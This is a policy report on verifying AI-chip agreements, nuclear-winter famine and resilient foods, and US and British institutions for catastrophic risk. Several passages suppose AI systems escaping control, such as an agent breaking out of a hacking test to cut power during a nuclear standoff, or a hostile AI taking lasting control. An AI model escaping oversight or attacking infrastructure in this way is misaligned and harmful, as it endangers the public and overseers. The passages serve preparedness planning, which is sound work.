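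Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of power and has cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. One with 1,000 uses cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was small and intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a state worked hard to conceal them.

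If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would mainly need this search at the start of an agreement. Hidden chips would also wear out and fall behind newer ones. The longer governments wait to start a register, the more untracked chips there will be.

### Which AI dangers inspectors could reach

Verification reduces risk only if the rule it checks is worthwhile. Inspectors could help enforce a rule that developers must test whether large models can help with biological weapons before releasing them, or must stop training a model that can copy itself. Such rules would address misuse and loss of control, which most nuclear measures barely affect.

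Chip inspections would do little about AI in nuclear command. A program that sorts radar signals may need only a few chips, and it would run in a secret military building that no government would open to foreigners. The pledges on human control cover the launch decision but not civilian laboratories, where chip inspections would be more useful. Because the benefit of inspections lies mostly outside nuclear war, it is unlikely to be counted twice.

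AI agreements face strategic as well as technical obstacles. War on the Rocks argues that great powers will hesitate to accept limits while they are unsure what military advantages AI will bring, and will be reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. Inspections can add to this reluctance. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. For example, inspectors checking an AI agreement might learn how a model works or where to attack a data centre.

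Private ownership also makes verification harder, because companies would have to open their sites. But Perry World House points out that AI's commercial origins help too, because companies' testing practices are already partly public and governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to a classified programme.

Countries would also want something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda doubts that an equivalent bargain for AI will be easy to find. One possibility is access to chips. The United States bans many exports to China outright because it cannot see how buyers use the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on use could replace some of these bans, which would let American companies sell more.

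The history of nuclear verification suggests starting small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and expanded over decades. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI agreement might likewise begin with voluntary visits to a few data centres. Its drafters should avoid repeating the early safeguards' mistake of giving inspectors weak powers to look for secret sites. Correcting that mistake required each state to ratify a new agreement, and some never did.

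### What nuclear inspectors could gain

Future nuclear treaties may need to limit warheads in storage, which New START did not cover. An inspector would then have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without learning how the warhead works. Nuclear laboratories have developed information barriers for this purpose. A detector measures the object's radiation, a computer in a sealed box compares the result with what a warhead should produce, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

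The host fears that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that it shows green whatever it measures. Inspectors of AI companies would face nearly the same problem, because they must confirm that a company ran a certain model without seeing the model themselves. If AI companies paid for better methods of proving that a chip contains no hidden functions, nuclear laboratories could use those methods too.

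Measuring warheads may not require such advanced hardware, however. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a prototype for this task around the 6502, the 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. The processor is simple enough to inspect, and nobody who made one in the 1970s could have known it would be used in a warhead detector. AI chips are far more complex, so methods for securing them might be excessive for measuring warheads.

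AI could also help analyse inspection data. The Federation of American Scientists lists verification support and the sorting of satellite images among the less risky uses of AI in the nuclear field. IAEA cameras record long stretches in which nothing moves, and software could pick out the moments when something does. A state might learn which movements the software ignores, so people should still review some of the footage it rejects. If 1 per cent of the rejected clips showed a container being moved, reviewing 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

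Better verification tools would not revive nuclear arms control by themselves. New START had working verification but expired because of the war in Ukraine, China's growing arsenal and poor relations between Washington and Moscow. The main nuclear benefit would come later, if governments wanted a treaty on stored warheads and the equipment to verify it already existed.

### Sharing inspectors and laboratories

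Verification specialists are scarce, and an AI agreement would need many of them. If most of them were hired from the IAEA, nuclear safeguards could collapse. There is little public evidence on whether specialists are already moving from nuclear work to AI, so estimates of the effect on either field rest mostly on judgment.

Some nuclear verification skills would transfer to AI better than others. Someone who has designed tamper-proof seals, planned surprise visits or negotiated what an inspector may photograph could do similar work for data centres. A chemist who measures plutonium would need retraining to read a chip's records, as would a chip engineer to work in an enrichment plant. Participants at the Federation's meeting described a wide gap between policymakers who do not understand AI models and AI developers who do not understand nuclear operations. A few people who knew both fields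 could therefore be very useful.

Work on AI verification might also preserve nuclear inspection skills. New START inspections halted years ago, and experts with nothing to inspect will eventually retire or find other jobs. Designing and testing AI inspections would keep some of them in practice. OpenAI has already paid for research on nuclear verification, since Baker did most of his 2023 study as its contractor. The drawback of such funding is that AI companies have a stake in which inspections governments consider practical.

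The danger of losing staff to AI work is greatest at the IAEA, which has hundreds of sites to inspect and cannot leave posts empty while it trains replacements. AI companies can also pay far more than an international agency. A new AI inspectorate could limit the damage by recruiting mainly engineers from the chip industry and briefly borrowing nuclear specialists to train them. Funders could ask the nuclear institutions they support to report each year how many verification staff they have lost to AI work and how many they have replaced.

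## Resilient food and backup infrastructure

Resilient food is food that people can produce at scale after a collapse in sunlight, trade or industry. Examples include seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit research group, studies how to feed everyone after a loss of sunlight or a loss of electricity and industry.

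### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is a period of cold and dim sunlight that could follow a nuclear war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress ordered, traces the steps that would lead to it:

1. Fires. Heat from the explosions ignites material kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires among the rubble. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising air.
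2. Soot. Rain soon removes soot that stays in the lower atmosphere. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain there for years and spread around the world.
3. Cooling. The soot blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall starts to change within about two weeks.
4. Crop loss. Crops grow more slowly in the cold, and many fail to ripen. Countries that usually export food may then keep it for themselves.

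Forest fires have shown that smoke can rise this high. After large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, sunlight warmed the dark smoke and lifted it far into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But each fire produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in the main famine study would produce 250 times that amount.

### Famine estimates

That study, by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022), combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. *Extinction of the human species* gives its headline results as more than 2 billion possible deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The full estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere:

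| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, some with larger weapons than others. The last is a war among the major powers, which would cool cropland by almost 15 °C at the worst point and cut calories from the main crops by about 90 per cent. The smallest war would cut those calories by 7 per cent, which would still be a larger fall than any since records began in 1961.

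The last column assumes that all food trade stops, that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. It is therefore not a straightforward forecast of deaths. The study also left out new foods and changes in farming, which would reduce the toll, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase it.

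### The dispute over soot

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war and predicted that much less soot would form and spread, so the effects would be milder. Alan Robock (one of Xia's co-authors) and others replied that the simulation modeled a fire in a suburb of Atlanta, which contains far less fuel than a dense South Asian city.

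The National Academies found that the fires, their smoke and how people would respond are among the least certain steps. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well rubble burns or how much soot the rain would wash out as the smoke rises. The Academies did no modelling of their own and did not settle the dispute.

They also thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and the largest of the four scenarios they suggested for future studies has 2,000 warheads. The 4,400-weapon war is extreme by that standard, and it would use more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states together have with operational forces. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the Academies want researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm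 of possible outcomes".

If Reisner's team is right, resilient food is worth much less as protection against nuclear war, though it could still help with volcanic eruptions and crop diseases.

### Producing food without normal harvests

Researchers have proposed several responses, which would become available at different speeds:

- Stored food. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, put world stocks at about half a year's supply. Storing enough for five to ten years would be very expensive, and buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished.
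- Redirected animal feed. In Xia's model, 16 million tonnes of soot cuts American food calories by 46 per cent if farmers feed their animals as usual, but by less than 1 per cent if people eat half of the feed grain. At 150 million tonnes this barely helps, because the feed crops fail too.
- Cold-tolerant crops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looked for the crops that could feed New Zealand from the least land if all trade stopped. Wheat and carrots came out best, but the country's current frost-resistant crops would fall 71 per cent short in the most severe winter.
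- Seaweed. Jehn and colleagues (2024), in *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war*, estimated that tropical farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of human food demand within 9 to 14 months. Much of this would be animal feed and fuel.
- Greenhouses. Alvarado and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling of greenhouse crop production in low sunlight scenarios*, designed simple greenhouses of timber and plastic film. These could meet 36 per cent of the world's food needs after a year and all of them after 30 months. The food would cost about $2.30 more per dry kilogram than today, and the supply of plastic film would limit how fast people could build.
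- Sugar from wood. Paper mills already break wood into fibres, which added equipment could turn into sugar. Throup and colleagues (2022) estimated that converted mills could start production in about five months. Sugar provides energy but no protein.
- Single-cell protein. Bacteria in tanks can turn natural gas or hydrogen into an edible powder. García Martínez and colleagues (2021) estimated that hydrogen plants could meet 3 to 10 per cent of the world's protein needs after a year of round-the-clock construction.

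Most of these estimates come from researchers connected with ALLFED, and no country has tried to expand production of any of these foods at the speed required. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which presents balanced diets made from resilient foods, acknowledges major uncertainty about how much industry, energy and trade would survive.

Trade may matter as much as technology. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled the global food network and found that a severe loss of sunlight could cut imports by 50 to 100 per cent in many countries. Some large exporters, including the United States and Russia, would be among the worst hit. In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, García Martínez and Denkenberger (2025) treat maintaining trade and rapidly expanding production as central to preventing mass starvation.

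Countries could also get more calories from the food they already have. In preliminary ALLFED modelling of the 150-million-tonne case without trade, ending the use of crops for animal feed and biofuel, reducing waste and rationing stored food roughly tripled the calories available. But the modelling assumed that power, transport and communications still worked.

### A calorie budget for the world

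A simple budget for the 150-million-tonne case shows why speed matters. It assumes that the whole world shares its food equally, which is very optimistic.

| | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| Survival ration in Xia's study | 1,911 |
| Remaining crops, livestock and fish, with no waste | about 650 |
| Gap | about 1,260 |

If the world starts with half a year of survival rations in storage and uses them only to fill the gap, they last:

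0.5 × 1,911 ÷ 1,260 ≈ 0.76 years

This is about nine months, while the cold would last for years. If greenhouse production rises steadily to Alvarado's 36 per cent after one year and 100 per cent after 30 months, the stores last just over a year, and greenhouses cover the shortfall from about month 20. Between the stores running out and month 20, the world is short of about one month's food per person, which seaweed, sugar and bacterial protein would have to supply.

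If greenhouse construction started three months late, the shortage would grow to about three months' food per person. A government that already had designs, suppliers and a rationing plan could avoid much of that delay. Most of the early benefit of spending on resilient food would therefore come from planning and trials, which cost far less than building factories that might never be needed.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that if the United States lost all its farming, it could probably build enough food factories before its reserves ran out, even without warning and with stocks at their yearly low. It adds that current single-cell protein is not a complete diet, so the country would also have to expand production of other foods or supplements, which would be difficult.

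### Losing electricity and industry

A cyberattack on power grids, an electromagnetic pulse or a severe pandemic could stop industry without reducing sunlight. Fuel pumps and refineries would shut down, so tractors and lorries would soon run out of diesel. Factories would stop making fertiliser and pesticides. Crops would still grow, but farmers would harvest less and struggle to get food to cities. City dwellers would lose piped water within days, long before they starved.

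*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks, and by 35 to 48 per cent once those ran out. These losses are much smaller than in the worst nuclear winter, but people would have fewer ways to respond, because making single-cell protein requires electricity and factories could not produce plastic film for greenhouses.

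Farmers would need low-input methods, such as planting beans and clover to restore nitrogen to the soil, spreading manure, saving seed, and working with hand tools and animals. Many city dwellers would have to help in the fields, and few of them know how. Printed instructions and stocks of tools and seed would therefore be useful, especially in places that now depend on machinery.

People would also need to know where food was and how to get it. Shortwave radios could provide backup communications, since they can reach other continents without cables or satellites. Solar panels or hand cranks could power them, and metal containers could protect spares from an electromagnetic pulse. A few thousand trained operators could pass on farming advice, organise shipments and help stop rumours. There is less evidence here than for sunlight loss, because no large country has gone without industry for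 months, and in ordinary blackouts help arrives from places that still have power.

A nuclear war could block sunlight and disable infrastructure at the same time. Electromagnetic pulses and attacks on power stations might shut down the factories needed to make resilient food. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that most of the world's infrastructure would survive a loss of sunlight, which is more plausible for countries outside the war than for those in it.

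### Protection against four kinds of AI catastrophe

*It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists AI among the possible causes of a global food shock, along with war, pandemics and volcanoes. The benefit of resilience in a shock caused by AI would depend on what the AI did.

Resilient food and backup infrastructure would help most after an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure. If attackers used AI to wreck large power transformers in several countries and replacements took a year, radios, hand tools and seed could keep many people alive in the meantime. This would be true whether the attackers were a state, a terrorist group or an escaped AI system. The backups would have to work offline, because an AI system still active on the network could attack anything connected to the network. A greenhouse or food plant run by internet-connected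 software might fail along with the grid.

In an AI-assisted pandemic, food reserves would help mostly by letting households with several months of supplies stay at home while scientists developed a vaccine. Low-input farming would also help if industry shut down because too many workers were ill or afraid to come in. Resilient food would help much more against an engineered crop disease, because edible bacteria can be grown in tanks without crops.

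If AI triggered a nuclear war, resilient food would save the same people as after any other nuclear war. In the worst case in Xia's study, it could not save the 360 million people killed directly, but it might feed many of the 5.3 billion who would otherwise go without food. Estimates of the measure's total value should count these lives only once, rather than under both nuclear and AI risk.

Resilience would offer almost no protection against a hostile AI system that had taken lasting control. Scattered groups might survive longer with hidden food, but the AI could find or destroy their supplies. A food catastrophe would pass as the sky cleared, but Denkenberger and colleagues treat an AI catastrophe of this kind as likely to end in extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

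But backup infrastructure might help before an AI system had secured control. Governments might have to shut down data centres or large parts of the internet to stop a system that was spreading through computer networks. They would hesitate if hospitals, water companies and food distributors could not work without these services. Offline backups would make a shutdown less deadly and therefore easier to order. This may be the best argument that resilience helps with loss of control, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

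### Resilient food compared with AI safety research

The best-known comparison of the two fields treats them as competing uses of the same money. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much value each would add to humanity's long-term future per dollar. They ran a computer model 32,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values.

For nuclear winter, the calculation multiplies the yearly chance of nuclear war by the number of years that preparations would stay useful, the share of the future's value that a war would destroy, and the share of that loss that preparations would prevent. One version of the model uses the judgments of Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford and one of the paper's authors. With his average inputs, the result is roughly:

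0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.20 ≈ 0.005

Spending about $40 million would therefore preserve about 0.5 per cent of the future's value. A second version uses a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. On average, they thought nuclear war would destroy 42 per cent of the future's value, whereas Sandberg estimated 7 per cent. This version takes its war probabilities from the false-alarm model by Barrett and colleagues, but lowers them to reflect decades without such a war.

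The model assumes there will be about 500 AI safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their work would prevent about 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher would cost about $6 million over a career and bring more than one other person into the field.

The model gave these probabilities that resilient food does more good per dollar than AI safety research:

| Spending on resilient food | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
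|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 98% | 99% |
| The average dollar of about $100 million | 92% | 97% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when the authors set three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, to values unfavourable to resilient food. But the percentages measure only the uncertainty within the model, and the authors warn that the uncertainty about its structure and about predicting the far future is much larger.

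David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which ran the survey. Only 8 of the 32 researchers it contacted replied, including four affiliated with ALLFED and two of the paper's authors. The paper acknowledges that this could bias the results in favour of food.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three reviews of the preprint *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, along with the authors' replies. The reviewers gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. In *Evaluation 1*, Alex Bates (2023), who gave the lowest score, objected that a mediocre case for resilient foods could look excellent when compared with a poor case for AI safety. He wanted a comparison with doing nothing. The authors replied that they had also published absolute estimates, and that they meant to attract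 money to resilient foods, not to take it away from AI safety.

Bates also called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could prevent roughly 40 per cent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. The authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. In the model, resilient food was 10 to 20 times as cost-effective as AI safety on average over the first $100 million, so a tenfold increase in its cost would remove most or all of that advantage.

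The result also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In Sandberg's inputs, preparations stay useful for about 75 years, but according to the paper, advanced AI could make them obsolete by destroying humanity or providing better technology. If that happened in 10 years, the 0.5 per cent would fall to 0.07 per cent.

Another possible drawback is that leaders might fear nuclear war less if they knew their people could eat afterwards. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter had influenced his decision to reduce Soviet weapons. One estimate, based on the history of Cold War arsenals, is that this effect would cancel about 1 per cent of the benefit. The two versions used average values of 4 and 0.4 per cent. Gorbachev had several reasons to cut weapons, including a failing economy, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

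The case for preparing for smaller food shocks does not rely on predictions about the far future. The paper cites an estimate that preparing for a sudden 10 per cent fall in world food production would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each. Its own estimate for AI safety, counting only people alive now, is $16 to $12,000 per life saved.

ALLFED researchers have made the same comparison for the loss of industry, with less one-sided results. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues found a 50 to 88 per cent chance that spending about $40 million on preparing for such a loss would do more good than spending it on AI safety. They still concluded that AI safety was the more important problem and should receive more money in total.

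Neither comparison shows that resilience reduces AI risk. Anca Hanea (2023), in *Evaluation 2*, questioned whether the food and AI halves of the first model were independent, and the authors agreed that they were not. For example, AI in nuclear command could change the chance of war, and a war could destroy the factories that make AI chips. They had left such links out to keep the model manageable, so the model does not count any benefit of resilient food in helping people survive an AI attack on the power grid.

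## Government institutions for all catastrophic risks

Food reserves and backup radios are only useful if someone has planned how to use them. Many governments give this job to an all-hazards office, which prepares for the effects many disasters share, such as power loss and mass casualties, instead of writing a separate plan for each cause. These offices mostly deal with storms and floods. In 2022 the US Congress told federal emergency planners to prepare for nuclear war and dangerous new technologies as well.

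### The US law of 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. As set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, it covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies, but it doesn't name AI. It assigns most of the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

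| Duty | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the risks | Secretary | December 2023, then every 10 years |
| Strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, added as an annex to federal emergency plans | Secretary | None |
| National exercise to test the strategy | Head of FEMA | One year after the annex |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary | One year after the exercise |

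The missing deadline is a serious weakness. The exercise and the final report both depend on the annex, so the department can put off all three indefinitely.

The law's planning assumptions are much stronger. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that a disaster has disabled several kinds of infrastructure and left state and local governments largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy fighting, or otherwise unable, to help much. These conditions would fit a nuclear war or an AI-enabled attack on power and water during a conventional war.

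The original bill, from Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, would have created an interagency task force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*. The final law instead requires the Secretary to consult officials across the government, including those responsible for nuclear security, arms control and technical standards. It gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The Secretary can therefore ask the Pentagon how AI might affect early warning but cannot order it to make changes.

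### RAND's assessment

The department and FEMA asked a research centre run by RAND to carry out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. RAND published it in autumn 2024, about ten months after the department's own report was due.

The researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. They counted nuclear war and AI among the growing risks, but did not expect supervolcanoes or impacts to become more dangerous. They treated AI largely as a possible cause of other catastrophes. Their chapter on AI considers nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the breakdown of government and infrastructure, and "global human disempowerment", in which people lose control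 of their future. Adding up the six risks would therefore count an AI-triggered nuclear war twice.

Congress had asked for expert estimates of the combined risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues warned that the uncertainties were large. They recommended federal research to reduce them, and plans that would work despite any that remained. Nuclear risk is also hard to estimate. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) points out that intelligence assessments describe what adversaries might do, but leave out how American plans and adversaries' choices affect each other. A risk estimate based on these assessments could miss the risk of a war that neither side intended.

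The ten-year interval between reports suits supervolcanoes. It is far too long for AI, since the next report is not due until 2033.

### What happened to the strategy and the exercise

By December 2026 there was no public sign that the department had added the annex, so the one-year period for holding the exercise had apparently not begun. Federal policy had also moved away from the idea behind the law. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of preparedness policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) describes a shift from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one, with more responsibility for states and cities.

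The order also called for a National Risk Register within 240 days, by mid-November 2025. The register was still unfinished in October 2026, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promised to help develop it. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the agency also plans to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches". Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) reports that CISA's strategy lists superintelligence among the technologies the agency will help to secure.

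Ranking risks could give rare catastrophes a high priority. An event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, far more than hurricanes do in the United States. But the register will cover risks to infrastructure, so it may omit a mistaken missile launch or an AI system that escapes its developers.

The shift to the states conflicts more directly with the 2022 law. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which followed in June, builds on the view that states and cities manage preparedness best, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026). That may be right for a flood, but the 2022 law assumes a catastrophe would disable state and local governments too.

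FEMA has also shrunk since Congress gave it these duties. According to CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026), House Democrats wrote in May 2026 that the agency had lost more than 5,000 employees since January 2025 and that nearly half of its 38 top posts were vacant. Funding lapses had disrupted its work for more than 100 days. Bob Fenton, FEMA's acting head, said just over 30 per cent of the disaster workforce was available, which he called normal.

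A council appointed by Trump reported on FEMA's future that month. A summary by the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) says that states should expect federal help only for "truly significant events", and that the report emphasizes emerging threats and continuity of government. In principle, this could free FEMA to prepare for catastrophes. But *May 2026 The FEMA Review Council Report*, a critical newsletter from Disasterology (2026), estimates that the proposals would probably cut about half of FEMA's staff. Most of the proposals would need Congress to act.

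### Global Shield's claims

Global Shield lobbies governments to manage global catastrophic risk. Six members of Founders Pledge and its catastrophic risks fund gave $550,000 to help launch it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, later recommended another $2.32 million over two years for work starting in the United States and Australia.

The 2022 law already required an assessment, and the department and FEMA commissioned RAND to help produce it. The official record does not support Founders Pledge's statement to donors that Global Shield drove action in Congress, "leading to RAND's assessment". Another Founders Pledge page says only that Global Shield held a summit on the law in September 2024 and that RAND published its assessment afterwards. The summit may have drawn attention to the findings, but it can hardly have caused a long study published a few weeks later.

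Founders Pledge also credits Global Shield with helping to secure a mandatory review of continuity plans, which keep the government working in an emergency. It cites no law, so the claim is harder to check. The Trump administration ordered its own overhaul of continuity policy in 2025, which makes the effect of the lobbying even harder to judge.

Senate records confirm that Global Shield has access to lawmakers. Its director, Jared Brown, testified in May 2025 about the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers. In *The DPA and Preparing the Nation for Global Catastrophic Risk* (Brown, 2025), he warned that officials often plan to use these powers without knowing whether industry could supply the goods.

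### Britain's risk register

Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and score its likelihood and impact on five-point scales. The 2025 edition includes large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and a "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries. It has no public score for a nuclear attack on Britain.

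The 2023 edition treated AI differently, classing it as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up slowly, and gave it no score. In 2025 the government moved such risks into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. This is reasonable for gradual damage from disinformation, but not for an AI system that escapes and shuts down the power grid within days. Officials would probably handle that as a cyberattack or a power failure, both of which have entries in the register.

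Each risk has a lead department. The technology department leads on AI, while defence and foreign policy officials handle most nuclear risks. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, coordinates their work. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local bodies such as councils, police forces and hospitals to assess risks and plan for emergencies, but places no equivalent duty on ministers.

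Britain's official inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the lead-department system did not suit emergencies affecting the whole country. The government responded by strengthening the Cabinet Office's role but kept lead departments. Britain therefore has a finished register with a named owner for each risk, which the United States lacks. But neither country has one office responsible for both nuclear and AI catastrophe.

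### What one office can share

An all-hazards body is most useful for work that depends on the damage rather than its cause.

| Function | In a nuclear catastrophe | In an AI catastrophe | Limit on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of government | Successors survive an attack on the capital | Officials can work without networks they no longer trust | A bunker does not protect against corrupted data |
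| Emergency communications | Links survive explosions and electromagnetic pulses | Links stay separate from the internet | Equipment built for one danger may fail in the other |
| Stockpiles | Food, fuel and medicine | The same, plus masks for an engineered pandemic | Radiation drugs have no use in a blackout |
| Exercises | Officials practise decisions under attack | Officials practise shutting down infected systems | Each needs its own experts |
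| Warning | Satellites and radars detect missiles | Laboratories and network operators report incidents | Only the system for alerting leaders and the public is common |

An all-hazards body such as FEMA could not take over launch policy, which depends on secret military plans that emergency managers do not see. It would also struggle to set standards for AI developers, because that requires engineers who can test a model and a regulator who can stop its release, and FEMA has neither. Such a body would therefore mostly limit harm after a catastrophe begins, rather than prevent one.

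The one important exception is that during a crisis, an office in contact with both the armed forces and AI laboratories could help prevent a war by finding out what caused an unexplained failure.

### A blackout during a nuclear crisis

The exercise required by the 2022 law could test this. Suppose the United States and Russia are in a military standoff and both have raised their nuclear readiness.

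1. Midnight. Power fails across the north-eastern United States and ordinary phone networks overload. FEMA, grid operators, the Pentagon and the White House have to reach one another by backup links.
2. First hour. Satellites show no missile launch or nuclear explosion, and forecasters report no solar storm. The players have to get both facts to the officials managing the standoff.
3. Third hour. Engineers discover that an intruder with stolen passwords opened circuit breakers from rented servers abroad. This could be a Russian attack or a runaway AI agent.
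4. Fourth hour. An engineer at an American AI laboratory notices that an agent has escaped from a hacking test. She has to know whom to call, and that person has to know who is handling Russia.
5. Sixth hour. Continuity staff want to move senior leaders to a bunker, and the air force wants to disperse its bombers. Both steps would protect the country, but Moscow could mistake them for preparations to attack. Someone has to decide whether to explain them over the hotline.
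6. Second day. Technicians ask to shut down several data centres to stop the agent. Hospitals and water companies depend on those data centres, and their generators are running low on diesel.

The engineer's call could matter more than anything else. Suppose that after the third hour, officials think a Russian attack is three times as likely as a runaway agent, which makes the chance of an attack 75 per cent. If the laboratory's report is 20 times as likely if its agent is responsible as if Russia is attacking, the odds of an attack change from 3 to 1 to 3 to 20, and its chance falls to about 13 per cent. If the report stays in the laboratory or reaches only a cybersecurity office, the president's advisers will still think the chance is 75 per cent. Even if they receive the report, they should not rule out an attack, because Russia might have hijacked the agent.

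Observers could measure how long the report took to reach those advisers and count the steps players took because they assumed an attack. They could also rerun the exercise with a Russian attack as the true cause, to check that players had not learned to blame AI by default.

Agencies already hold similar exercises. *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise (SWx TTX)* (Turner, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes one on solar storms, held at a laboratory in Maryland on 8 and 9 May 2024. The strongest solar storm in two decades reached Earth the next day. A nuclear and AI exercise would be harder to arrange because it would involve secret military procedures and private companies, but a first version could use invented procedures.

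### Whether a broad mandate dilutes specialist work

Critics of all-hazards bodies argue that a broad mandate weakens specialist work, because an office responsible for everything will have too few experts on any one danger and will spend its time on whatever happens most often. FEMA is a plausible example. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* notes that Congress has repeatedly added to the agency's duties, and hurricanes come every year. FEMA's main national exercise in 2024 was about a large hurricane (FEMA 2024), and the exercise that CBS News watched in May 2026 was also about a hurricane.

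Britain's experience before COVID-19 gives this criticism some support. Its register had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks for years. When the government began preparing for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal, the Cabinet Office moved 56 of the 94 staff in its emergency planning unit to that work, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). Some pandemic planning stopped. But the auditors also found that the exit preparations had improved some departments' ability to handle a crisis.

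Before COVID-19, British specialists had planned in detail for the wrong disease. The COVID-19 inquiry found that the country had prepared mainly for influenza and had given too little thought to stopping another kind of virus from spreading. Plans based on how a disease might spread, rather than on one familiar example, would have been more useful.

South Korea's response to COVID-19 is the best evidence for keeping specialists. After an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in 2015, the country strengthened its disease control agency and created a fast route for approving new tests. It approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, about two weeks after confirming its first case. An office for general emergencies could have delivered these tests but not designed or approved them.

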